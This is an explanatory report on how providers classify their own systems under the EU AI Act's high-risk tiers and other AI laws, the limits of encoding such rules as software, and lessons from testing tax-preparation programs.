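# Risks of provider self-classification in tiered AI regulation

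## How tiered AI rules let providers classify themselves

Tiered AI regulation sorts AI systems or models into legal categories, called tiers, and attaches heavier duties to the higher ones. Software that drafts marketing emails may carry almost no duties, while software that helps decide who gets a job carries many. Under the main AI laws passed so far, the company selling a product usually decides which tier it belongs in, a practice called self-classification. The company compares the rule with its product and acts on its conclusion, often before any official has heard of the product. Under-classification occurs when a company puts a system in a lower tier than the rules require, whether by mistake or on purpose.

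The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most elaborate version of this arrangement. It calls the company that classifies the system the "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which defines a provider as any person, company or public body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for a fee or for free. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. If a supermarket chain buys hiring software, the chain is the deployer and the firm whose name is on the software is the provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code.

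Legislators use tiers because AI products differ widely in how much they can harm people. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes most AI systems as posing little or no risk and lists four levels: nine banned practices, high-risk uses, limited-risk uses, and everything else. (General-purpose models have separate tiers, and the Act presumes that the top one begins at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.) High-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Commission's working document for its 2025 amendments repeats an earlier estimate that at most 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. Their providers would each pay up to about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Tiers spare providers of the remaining applications these costs.

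Letting providers classify their own systems also saves public money. The Act follows EU product safety law, in which the manufacturer declares that a product complies and national authorities check some products later. An authority that classified every AI system in advance would need a large expert staff, and many member states told the Commission that they lacked the money and staff even for the supervision the Act already requires of them.

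### Classifying a system and certifying it

Self-classification is easy to confuse with self-certification, which the AI Act also uses. Classification determines whether the high-risk requirements apply. Certification, which the Act calls conformity assessment, is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets those requirements, and a provider that classifies its system honestly can still carry out this process carelessly.

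Outside assessors are involved only at the certification stage, and rarely even then. Among the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists by name, only biometric systems currently involve them, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer. For hiring, credit scoring or exam marking, the provider both picks the tier and certifies its own compliance. Even where the law requires an outside assessor, that assessor sees only systems that providers have already classified as high-risk. A faulty certification still leaves a technical file and a signed declaration to inspect, but when a provider wrongly classifies a system as not high-risk, most of that paperwork is never produced.

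### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces in its original wording, contains two routes into the high-risk tier.

The product route covers AI inside goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system is high-risk on this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the relevant safety law requires the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Providers have little room to interpret the assessment requirement, since a different statute sets it, but they have more room to interpret "safety component".

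Regulation 2026/1744 narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) adds that the provider determines this purpose. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under the next paragraph, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever its purpose. A manufacturer can therefore describe the software that schedules a lift as an energy-saving feature, but this keeps the software outside the definition only if a malfunction could not hurt anyone. The regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope and into its own sectoral law. The Commission had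 planned to clarify "safety component" through guidelines, but the narrower definition was introduced during the legislative negotiations.

Under the listed-use route, a system is high-risk by default if it is intended for a use described in Annex III of the Act. The annex names eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, and describes particular uses within each. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is CV-sorting software for recruitment.

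The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes the description that it then uses to determine the tier. Its freedom to do so is somewhat limited because sales material counts. A firm that tells customers its software finds the best candidates will struggle to convince an authority that the software only files documents.

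### The exemption filter

Under Article 6(3), the exemption filter, a system that falls within a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions. The conditions below closely follow the Commission's wording, and the hiring examples are illustrations.

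- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs in twenty file formats into one.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as tidying the prose of an interview report.
- It detects decision-making patterns, or departures from earlier ones, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a human properly reviews it. Software that flags a recruiter whose rejections have suddenly changed might qualify.
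- It performs a task preparatory to an assessment, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

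A programmer could check some of this from a specification, but much of it, including "narrow", "preparatory" and "materially influencing", requires judgement. The Act leaves the Commission to provide examples in guidelines, which it has published in draft.

### One CV tool, step by step

Suppose a firm sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant out of 100. Recruitment is a listed use, so the tool is high-risk by default. It stays high-risk even if the firm argues that scoring is only preparatory because a recruiter makes the final choice. The tool uses each applicant's data to evaluate their suitability, which is profiling, so the profiling exclusion prevents any condition in the filter from exempting it.

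Now suppose the firm sells a simpler version that extracts each applicant's name, degrees and dates of employment and puts them in a table. The tool is still used for recruitment, but the firm can plausibly claim that it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, since copying these details into a table doesn't evaluate anyone. The firm therefore decides that the tool is not high-risk.

The hard cases lie between the two versions. One customer asks for a column for "years of relevant experience", so the software must now determine which jobs were relevant. Another asks to sort by that column, and recruiters stop reading after the first thirty rows. No single change looks like a move from clerical work to evaluation, and the firm's original assessment may have been correct at the time. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer that goes further and repurposes the table tool for ranking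 can itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

Once the firm claims the filter, it has two duties. Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before the tool goes on the market and to give the document to a national authority on request. Otherwise, the firm doesn't have to send the assessment to anyone, and it needs no one's approval. Article 49(2), in the amended text of the European Commission's *Article 49*, requires the firm to register itself and the tool in an EU database, also before the tool goes on sale. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the contents of this short entry: names and contact details, the trade name, a description of the intended purpose, the condition of the filter on which the provider relies, and whether the product is still on the market. Our firm would describe the purpose as something like "extracts data from CVs" and cite the first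 condition, and could then start selling the tool.

The public sees even less in policing, migration and border control. Registrations in these areas go into a restricted section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, and the provider does not have to state which condition it relied on.

### How an authority can overturn the decision

Article 80 sets out what happens when a classification is in doubt. The market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products after they reach the market, normally handles these cases. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 80*, the authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the provider wrongly classified it as not high-risk. The authority applies the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds the system high-risk, it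 orders the provider to bring the system into compliance and may set a deadline. If the system is in use in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. It may also run checks on its own initiative, using sources such as the EU database.

Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has been the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. Our CV firm answers to its national authority if it uses another company's language model, but that model's developer would answer to the AI Office if it launched a rival hiring tool.

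Article 99 caps fines for breaching a provider's high-risk duties at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €7.5 million or 1 percent for supplying incorrect or misleading information to an authority, and €35 million or 7 percent for banned practices. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures, and the Parliament and Council have now extended that treatment to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. A CV firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000 for breaching the high-risk duties.

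Under Article 80 itself, a wrong classification does not automatically lead to a fine. The provider becomes liable to one if it misses the authority's deadline for correcting the problem, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system in order to circumvent the requirements. A provider that had no such purpose and corrects the problem in time pays only for the compliance work it should have done at the start. This is humane, given how uncertain the law is, but it means that much of the deterrent depends on authorities finding wrong classifications, which requires them to know which systems have claimed the exemption.

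### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU nearly abolished the register of exempted systems. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that became Regulation 2026/1744, would have removed the duty to register these systems but kept the written assessment. The Commission reasoned that the systems pose no significant risk, so registering them was a disproportionate burden. This reasoning assumes the provider's conclusion is correct, but the main use of the register is to let others question that conclusion.

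The burden was also small. The Commission took 222,750 companies that use AI and assumed that a third also develop it, that a tenth of those have potentially high-risk applications, and that at most a fifth of these could use the filter. That left 1,485 companies, each spending two and a half hours at €40 an hour, or €148,500 a year across the EU. The whole package was supposed to save at least €297 million, 2,000 times as much. The figure of 1,485 rests on a chain of assumptions and leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, so it is a poor forecast of how many providers will claim the exemption. But even if it is ten times too low, the cost would be only about €1.5 million a year.

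In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned that deleting the duty would give providers an incentive to claim exemptions unduly and so avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Parliament and Council both restored it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the final deal. But the final regulation dropped two items from the required entry: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available. A reader of the database can still see that our firm relies on "narrow procedural task" but no longer why, and an authority in Portugal cannot tell from the entry whether the tool is on sale there. The reasons remain in the written assessment, which national authorities can request but the public cannot.

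The amendments also delayed the high-risk duties. These will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and late national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards and were still working on the rest.

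No authority has yet enforced a high-risk classification under these duties, because the duties are not yet binding. The postponement covers Article 6, including the filter, but does not mention Article 49 on registration. Article 80 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. On paper, authorities can therefore already overturn a provider's self-classification, although providers have no legal duty to classify their systems for another year.

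A system already on the market by December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If our firm sells its scoring tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The provider also makes the initial judgment on whether a later update counts as a significant change.

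### Who classifies outside the EU

Elsewhere, too, companies mostly make the first decision. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators to review in advance whether their systems are "high-impact" and lets them ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect the same month, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers calculate for themselves whether they meet these thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, likewise relies on the largest developers to recognise that they are covered. Colorado's AI Act, in the form the legislature passed in 2024 and later postponed, depended on whether a system was a substantial factor in a "consequential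 decision" such as hiring or lending, and left developers and deployers to judge that for themselves.

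## Turning law into software

The exemption filter looks like something a computer could apply, because it consists of a general rule, four alternative conditions and an exclusion for profiling. Lawyers and computer scientists have written statutes as programs since the 1970s. Such a program, called an encoding, returns a legal result once someone enters the facts of a case. If an encoding could classify AI systems reliably, providers would have little room to choose a convenient tier. Its reliability would depend on how much of the rule is logic and how much is judgement about the product.

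### From TAXMAN to Rules as Code

One of the first of these programs, TAXMAN, dealt with classification. The American legal scholar L. Thorne McCarty described it in 1977. Given the facts of a corporate reorganisation (who held which shares, who transferred what to whom), it worked out whether the reorganisation belonged to one of the categories that US law exempts from immediate tax. McCarty had picked an area with unusually formal rules, but even there courts had added looser tests that TAXMAN could not apply, such as whether a reorganisation had a genuine business purpose.

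In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published an encoding of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Most of the Act depends on plain facts such as place of birth and a parent's status. But it also treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise, so a conclusion may have to be withdrawn if the parents are later found. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, since adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) write in *Catala* that Sergot's team recognised the problem, and that large organisations never adopted the approach because law is difficult to translate and lawyers and programmers are too far apart.

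Governments later revived the idea under the name Rules as Code. The OECD's working paper, quoted by the legal research project COHUBICOL, describes it as drafting rules in languages that computers can read and use. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) presents it as a possible way to extract the meaning of statutes consistently. Coders first aimed to translate the law literally. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers now doubt the value of this and treat coding as a form of interpretation.

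France has the most instructive working examples. OpenFisca, an open-source project, re-implements French taxes and benefits in Python and supplies the calculations for public simulators, but its results are not legally binding. The tax office has its own program, written in M, a language it designed in 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) reconstructs that system and presents Mlang, a modern replacement for its compiler. The tax code runs to about 3,500 pages and the program to about 90,000 lines of M. The office had also added 35,000 lines of unpublished code in another language because M could not handle returns spanning several years.

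The team needed more than a year to work out how M handles a box the taxpayer leaves blank. In M, a blank added to a number counts as zero, but a blank multiplied by a number stays blank. No legislator voted on these rules, yet they affect the tax the program computes.

Mlang matched the official results on all 476 usable test cases, which tax office lawyers had written by hand. MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, the project's page, warns that passing the tests means only that Mlang reproduces the office's computation. The office's program could still misstate the law, and Mlang would copy the mistake. The project's original repository closed in January 2026, and code.gouv.fr's *Mlang* now lists the compiler under the tax office's account.

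### What an encoding contains

Software that encodes a statute needs conditions, such as "owned the house for at least two years", as well as exceptions, figures that change from year to year, and transitional rules for cases that span a change in the law.

Exceptions cause most of the difficulty in translating statutes into code, because statutes state the general rule first and qualify it later, sometimes after many paragraphs. Catala, a language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed with lawyers, follows the same order. Their main example is a US rule on selling a home. A seller who owned and lived in the house for two of the previous five years pays no tax on up to $250,000 of the gain. A later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet further conditions. In Catala, the coder writes the first cap as the general definition and the second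 as an "exception" to it, each directly beneath the paragraph it translates.

Internally, Catala represents such a definition as ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩, where the e's are exceptions, c is the condition of the general rule and v is its result. The computer evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, its value is the answer. If none applies, the answer is v when c is true, and the rule gives no answer when c is false. If two exceptions apply at once, the program stops with an error, because either the coder has made a mistake or the law contradicts itself. An exception can have its own exceptions, which the filter needs.

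Figures that change each year are easier to encode, but somebody has to update them. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) ran 2,000 synthetic US tax returns through an established tax calculator. Applying the previous year's law changed the tax by 1 percent or more on half of them.

Transitional rules keep an old legal position in force for a time. The AI Act has several, including one that exempts systems already on the market by December 2027. A programmer who worked only from Article 6 would miss this exemption, and the program would give wrong answers about many existing products.

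### A missing exception in French family benefits

Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. The amount varies with the number and ages of the children, household income, custody arrangements and whether the family lives in an overseas territory. The encoding took about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law.

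The team compared the program's results with those of the official online simulator on a set of test households and found no discrepancy. They then read the simulator's source code, which belongs to OpenFisca, and found a missing exception. Under article L755-12, the income cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories, but OpenFisca applied it to them. Its maintainers corrected the error after the team reported it.

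The test households had not exposed this error because none of them combined the relevant facts. The researchers knew where to look because they had written the law out exception by exception. The result supports encoding law as a way to check other software, although it concerns only one fault and comes from the language's own designers.

Lawyers can also miss errors in an encoding. The same team showed part of the US home-sale program to 18 law students with no programming experience, after planting a bug that replaced "at most" with "at least", or vice versa. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but five of them had missed the bug. The designers still found the results encouraging after a two-hour introduction.

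### The exemption filter as a program

The listed-use route into the high-risk tier fits into three rules:

```
Rule 1. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use (L).

Rule 2 is an exception to rule 1. A system is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task (N), improves a finished human activity (I), detects decision patterns within the Act's limits (D), or performs a preparatory task (R).

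Rule 3. Exception to rule 2: it is high-risk if it profiles people (P).
```

As a single formula, a system is high-risk when **L and (P or not (N or I or D or R))** is true.

Six yes-or-no inputs give 64 combinations, all of which a computer can check instantly. Half have no listed use and fall outside this route. Of the other 32, 17 are classified as high-risk: the 16 in which the system profiles people, and the one in which it neither profiles anyone nor meets any condition.

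For the scoring tool of the CV firm in the previous section, L and P are true, so the program returns "high-risk" whatever the firm enters for the four conditions. For the firm's table tool, L and N are true and P is false, so the program returns "not high-risk". If the firm adds the column for "years of relevant experience" to the table, the program still applies the rule correctly, but the result depends on how the firm judges the column. If the firm decides that picking out relevant jobs is still a narrow procedural task and does not evaluate the applicant, the program still returns "not high-risk". If it decides that the column evaluates the applicant, P becomes true and the program returns "high-risk".

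"Narrow" and "evaluate" are open-textured legal terms, which means that applying them requires judgement as well as facts. Most inputs to the filter combine such a term with something a machine can check.

| Input | What a machine can check | What the provider must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use | Whether the declared purpose matches a heading in Annex III | Whether the declaration describes the real purpose |
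| Narrow procedural task | Which data go in and come out | Whether the task is "narrow" and "procedural" |
| Improves a finished activity | Whether a person completed the work before the software ran | Whether the change only improves the work or alters its substance |
| Detects decision patterns | Whether a human assessment came first and someone opened the output for review | Whether the output influences the assessment, and whether the review is "proper" |
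| Preparatory task | Where the software sits in the sequence of steps | Whether it prepares the assessment or makes part of it |
| Profiling | Whether the software processes personal data automatically | Whether it "evaluates" aspects of a person |

The encoding has therefore moved the judgement into the inputs. The provider used to decide whether its system was high-risk. Now it decides whether the task is narrow and whether the software evaluates anyone, and the program assigns the tier from those answers. A firm that wants the lower tier needs a "yes" to one of the four conditions and a "no" on profiling. Honest mistakes can also put a system in the lower tier. Suppose a tool meets none of the conditions and profiles nobody, and a firm has a 10 percent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each condition. If those mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrong exemption is 1 − 0.9⁴, or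 about 34 percent.

Catala treats a yes-or-no condition as false until something makes it true, which usually suits statutes. In this program, though, a provider that skipped the profiling question would get the same result as one that answered "no". A careful coder would require an answer before the program classified the system.

Turning Article 6(3) into code also requires choosing how to interpret it, because it refers both to the absence of significant risk and to the four conditions. The three rules above follow a reading in which meeting one condition is enough. On another reading, the provider must also show separately that the system poses no significant risk. The two readings give different results for a tool that performs a narrow task badly, such as a CV converter that drops the second page of some applications. The converter is exempt under the first reading but may well be high-risk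 under the second. Coding the second reading would require a seventh input, "no significant risk", which is even more open-textured than the other six.

German hospital regulation, one of Bae's comparison cases, shows how unstable such a term can be. Hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures each year to remain entitled to offer them. A site below the threshold can still be entitled, depending on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over four years, the share of below-threshold sites that were entitled rose from 34 to 64 percent. A program can compare a hospital's count with the threshold, but it could not have predicted this change from the term's wording.

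### Three coders and the Australian Copyright Act

Two trained people may encode the same rule differently, even when its text is settled. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) reported preliminary results from an experiment on this, and *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) gave a full account.

Three legally trained research assistants spent two weeks encoding parts of the Australian Copyright Act, working up to seven and a half hours each week. In the first week they worked alone on exceptions to copyright infringement, such as fair dealing for research or study. At the start of the second week they met for two hours and agreed on names and definitions for the key terms, which the coding language calls atoms. They then worked alone again, on different sections. The researchers measured the overlap between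 each pair of coders as the number of atoms or rules the pair shared, divided by the average number the two had written.

| Average overlap between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after manual clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after manual clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Agreeing on terms made the coders' terms much more consistent but barely improved agreement on rules. The raw figures overstate the disagreement, because two coders can write the same rule in different ways. But even after the researchers removed some of those differences by cleaning up spelling, tense and structure, fewer than four in ten rules matched. The experiment had three coders and used different sections each week, so it cannot reliably estimate how much a meeting improves agreement in general.

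Some of the differences were about the law. One coder combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two words separately. Another passage lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, and one of the three coders encoded them as plain facts instead of obligations. An authority that asked three contractors to encode the exemption filter should expect similar differences, and a provider could choose whichever program gave it the lowest tier.

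The coders marked open-textured terms, such as "sufficient acknowledgement" of a work, with an asterisk in the description and a note that a person had to interpret them. Witt and colleagues would like a more robust way of flagging these terms. But even an asterisk is better than a plain yes-or-no box, because the user can see that the answer is an interpretation.

### Testing a rule against 10,901 company disclosures

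Researchers usually test an encoding against answers from someone who has read the same law, often the person who wrote the encoding. If the encoding and the answers share a misreading, the test does not detect it. Bae used an independent record, the annual reports of listed Korean companies, which state whether the company is a small or medium-sized enterprise. That status brings tax, financing and procurement benefits, so this is also a tiered rule under which companies classify themselves.

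The study, from November 2026, covers 10,901 firm-years (one company in one year) from 1,677 companies between 2015 and 2023. Bae wrote a program that applied the legal tests to each company's accounts. It compared three-year average revenue with a ceiling for the company's industry, checked total assets, and gave companies that outgrew the limits a three-year grace period. Bae then compared the result with what the company had disclosed.

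A transitional rule made the clearest difference. When Korea replaced its size tests in 2015, an addendum let companies that had qualified under the old tests keep their status until 31 March 2018. In each year from 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with 83 to 86 percent of disclosures without the addendum and 89 to 90 percent with it. Over all nine years, the addendum raised agreement only from 87.8 to 88.9 percent, because it had expired for most of them. Applying the higher 2025 revenue ceilings to the whole period raised the size test's agreement with the disclosures only from 85.3 to 85.8 percent, so in this case including the addendum mattered more than updating the figures.

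The addendum did not make clear whether companies could claim a further three-year grace period after their protected status ended. Bae's program was based on the assumption that they could not. The two readings gave different results in 189 firm-years, and the companies' disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. No court or ministry has settled the point, and the disclosures show only how the companies themselves applied the rule.

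Those disclosures are the companies' own judgement and are not covered by the audit of their accounts. The 89 percent agreement rate therefore measures how often the program and the company reach the same answer, and both can be wrong. A company may have misread the law or copied the sentence from last year's disclosure. Disclosures that give up the status are stronger evidence, because the company loses the benefits that come with it.

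Some disagreements arose because Bae's program left out an independence test that firms in large business groups can fail. Of 333 firm-years involving officially designated groups, the program classified 136 as small or medium-sized, whereas the companies claimed that status in only 12. Agreement between the program and the companies also fell to 76.8 percent where average revenue was within 20 percent of the ceiling, which is where a company has most reason to care about its classification.

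Bae also had four AI models write the program from different selections of the law. Giving the main model a fuller selection instead of a fixed list of provisions raised its score by 2.1 percentage points when measured against Bae's own program, but by only 0.6 points when measured against the disclosures. Some of this gap is expected because a model that copies Bae's program also copies its errors. The comparison still suggests that testing an encoding against an author's own reading of the law can overstate its accuracy. Other researchers have found inputs for which AI-written encodings of EU law give different results.

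### Where encoding helps

Encoding a rule like the filter has several advantages. The same answers always produce the same tier, regardless of which employee enters them or how close the product launch is. Coders also have to confront gaps that a reader can overlook, such as the unclear role of "significant risk". *Jersey’s project on parsing drafts for if-then structures for “Rules as Code”* (Waddington, 2023) describes an attempt to confront such gaps earlier by having legislative drafters mark a law's logical structure as they write it. Once a program exists, testers can try thousands of cases. The Mlang team generated about 30,000 artificial tax returns and reduced them to 275 that exercised parts of the code the official tests had never reached.

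Consistency is harmful when the program is wrong. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically compared data to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. Witt and colleagues report that legal errors in the system led to hundreds of thousands of false debts and a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. If many providers used the same faulty classification program, they would all make the same mistake, and none would stand out when an authority compared them.

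A court ruling also overrides an official encoding. Under Australia's constitution, for example, only courts can give a conclusive interpretation of a statute, and they do not advise coders in advance. A provider that relied on a program's "not high-risk" result would still have misclassified its system if a court later read "preparatory" more narrowly than the program's coders had.

Encoding the AI Act may be most useful for the list of answers it produces. The CV firm would have to record separately that its task is narrow and that it does not profile applicants, with its reasons for believing each. A regulator who requested the file could then go straight to the answer that the exemption depends on and test it against the software, for example by checking how the tool decides which of an applicant's jobs are "relevant".

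## Errors in tax software

Tax preparation programs are the longest-running case of large numbers of people using software to apply the law to themselves. A taxpayer answers questions about wages, children and expenses, the program applies the rules, and the taxpayer files the result. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) report in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* that more than 72 million Americans prepared their taxes without a professional in 2020. Tax rules depend mostly on amounts, dates and family relationships, which are much easier to establish than whether a task is "narrow", so software should handle tax better than it handles the exemption filter.

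### No answer key

Tax software is hard to test by comparing its answers with correct ones, because for most returns nobody has the correct answer. That answer depends on the taxpayer's circumstances, and working it out takes an accountant or a tax lawyer. Real returns are confidential, and the United States has no publicly available equivalent of the French tax office's test cases.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, checks electronic returns automatically. *IRS and private providers* (Zucker and Given, 2026) explains that these checks cover whether the lines add up and appear in the right order, but not whether a taxpayer's answers to the software's questions led to the right return. A software company has to submit only a handful of test returns correctly to gain access to the filing system.

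Metamorphic testing can find errors when the correct answer is unknown, by checking how two answers relate to each other. Nobody knows how many web pages a search for "used bicycles" should find, but adding the word "red" should not produce more of them. If it does, the search engine has a fault. To test tax software, the tester invents two taxpayers who differ in one respect and works out from the law how their results should compare. Americans over 65 get a larger standard deduction, for example, so a taxpayer over 65 should never owe more tax than a younger one who is otherwise identical.

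### Two taxpayers and one credit

The earned income credit supports workers with low and moderate incomes. Married Americans can file a tax return jointly or separately, but those who filed separately for 2020 could not claim the credit.

Suppose Ana is married, files separately for 2020 and enters $1,500 for the credit on line 27 of the form. The tester creates a second taxpayer, Ben, whose return is identical except that line 27 is zero. Neither is entitled to the credit, so the program should calculate the same refund for both. If it calculates $400 for Ben and $1,900 for Ana, it has allowed a credit that she cannot claim. The tester can detect this error without knowing whether $400 is the right refund for Ben.

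Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues write such a rule as a formula about two returns, x and y. F is the refund that the program computes, and a negative F means that the taxpayer owes money. In slightly simplified notation:

**If x and y are both "married filing separately" and match on everything except line 27, and line 27 is above zero in x and zero in y, then F(x) = F(y).**

The researchers call this a metamorphic relation. They worked with tax experts to write 16 such relations for tax year 2020, based on IRS forms and guidance. These cover age and disability, the earned income credit, the child tax credit, education credits and itemised deductions. Some relations need four taxpayers, because the size of a credit depends on income as well as on the number of children.

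### What TenForty found in OpenTaxSolver

The team built the relations into a tool called TenForty, after the US tax form 1040, and tried it on OpenTaxSolver, a popular open-source tax program. TenForty generates a return at random, alters it in the way the relation allows, runs both versions and compares the refunds. It then concentrates on returns like those that produced the largest discrepancies. If 90 variations on one return pass in a row, TenForty counts this as very strong evidence that at least 95 percent of such variations would pass.

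The researchers tested the program's 2018 to 2021 versions. They adjusted the relations to each year's law and ran every test ten times for 15 minutes. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every relation that applied to them. The 2020 version failed seven, and the 2021 version failed six. The table gives the average number of failed comparisons per run.

| What should be true | 2020 version | 2021 version |
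|---|---|---|
| Married people filing separately get no earned income credit | 16,381 of 19,936 | Rule changed; none failed |
| Joint filers above the income limit get no earned income credit | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| Married people filing separately get no education credit | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
| Joint filers with incomes of $180,000 or more get no education credit | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 |
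| For eligible joint filers, a larger education credit never lowers the refund | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
| Medical costs too small to deduct leave the refund unchanged | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |
| For joint filers, itemising more than the standard deduction never lowers the refund | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 |

The large numbers in the first four rows come from missing eligibility conditions. OpenTaxSolver accepted the credit the user entered and did not check whether the user's filing status or income ruled it out. In 2021 the law began allowing married people filing separately to qualify for the earned income credit, so the program passed that test even though no one had fixed it.

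A few failures appeared only when the refund was zero or very close to it, and the researchers attribute these to numerical approximation. The failures over medical costs probably had a different cause. These costs are deductible only above 7.5 percent of income, and from 2020 the program let users choose whether to itemise their deductions. The researchers suspect that the programmers did not apply the 7.5 percent threshold in every case where users make that choice.

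The failure rates do not measure the share of real users who get a wrong refund, because Ana would trigger the missing-condition fault only by claiming a credit she is ineligible for under the IRS instructions. The rates also cover only one open-source program, not the commercial products most people use. Passing all 16 relations would not prove a program correct, since a program that gave everyone a refund of zero would also pass.

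The method also applies to an encoding of the exemption filter. For a system that profiles people, changing the answer on "narrow procedural task" from no to yes should never change the tier. An authority could run thousands of such comparisons on a classification program without first deciding which tier any real product belongs in. It would still have to agree on the relations, each of which is an interpretation of the law that could be wrong.

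### Twenty free programs and a hurricane

Tax lawyers had found similar gaps by hand 16 years earlier. They tested how 20 free programs on the IRS website handled four invented households for tax year 2005. The lawyers worked for Nina Olson, then the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS. She described the results to a Senate committee in *Tax Return Preparation Options for Taxpayers* (Olson, 2006).

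One of the households was a law student in New Orleans who earned $25,000, paid $25,000 in tuition and lost belongings worth $17,000 in Hurricane Katrina. Normally she would have to subtract $100 plus 10 percent of her income, a total of $2,600, from the loss before deducting it. Congress had lifted that limit for Katrina victims and doubled the maximum of one education credit to $4,000. Of the 20 programs, seven calculated her tax correctly. Twelve ignored the special rule on losses, nine of those also missed the larger credit, and the remaining program failed to start a return.

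The programs generally handled the case of a single mother claiming the earned income credit well. That credit is a long-established rule, while the Katrina relief was only months old. OpenTaxSolver's faults also appeared after changes, and the French simulator in the previous section had missed an exception for overseas territories. Tax software seems to go wrong most often on new rules and exceptions, and the AI Act's filter is a new exception.

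Olson cautioned that her attorneys sometimes missed forms or answers that later testers found. Some of the errors may therefore have been the attorneys' own, although other people will probably also have trouble with a program that a tax attorney struggles to use.

### Official audits since then

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, repeated the exercise with its own scenarios in 2006. TIGTA's *Additional Action Is Needed to Expand the Use and Improve the Administration* (2007) reports that a quarter of the companies' programs did not allow certain valid credits unless the taxpayer also claimed an exemption for a dependant. The auditors told the IRS about the errors, and the IRS said it would notify the companies. The errors were still there when the auditors retested the programs in February 2007. The companies' agreement with the IRS did not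 require them to correct such errors.

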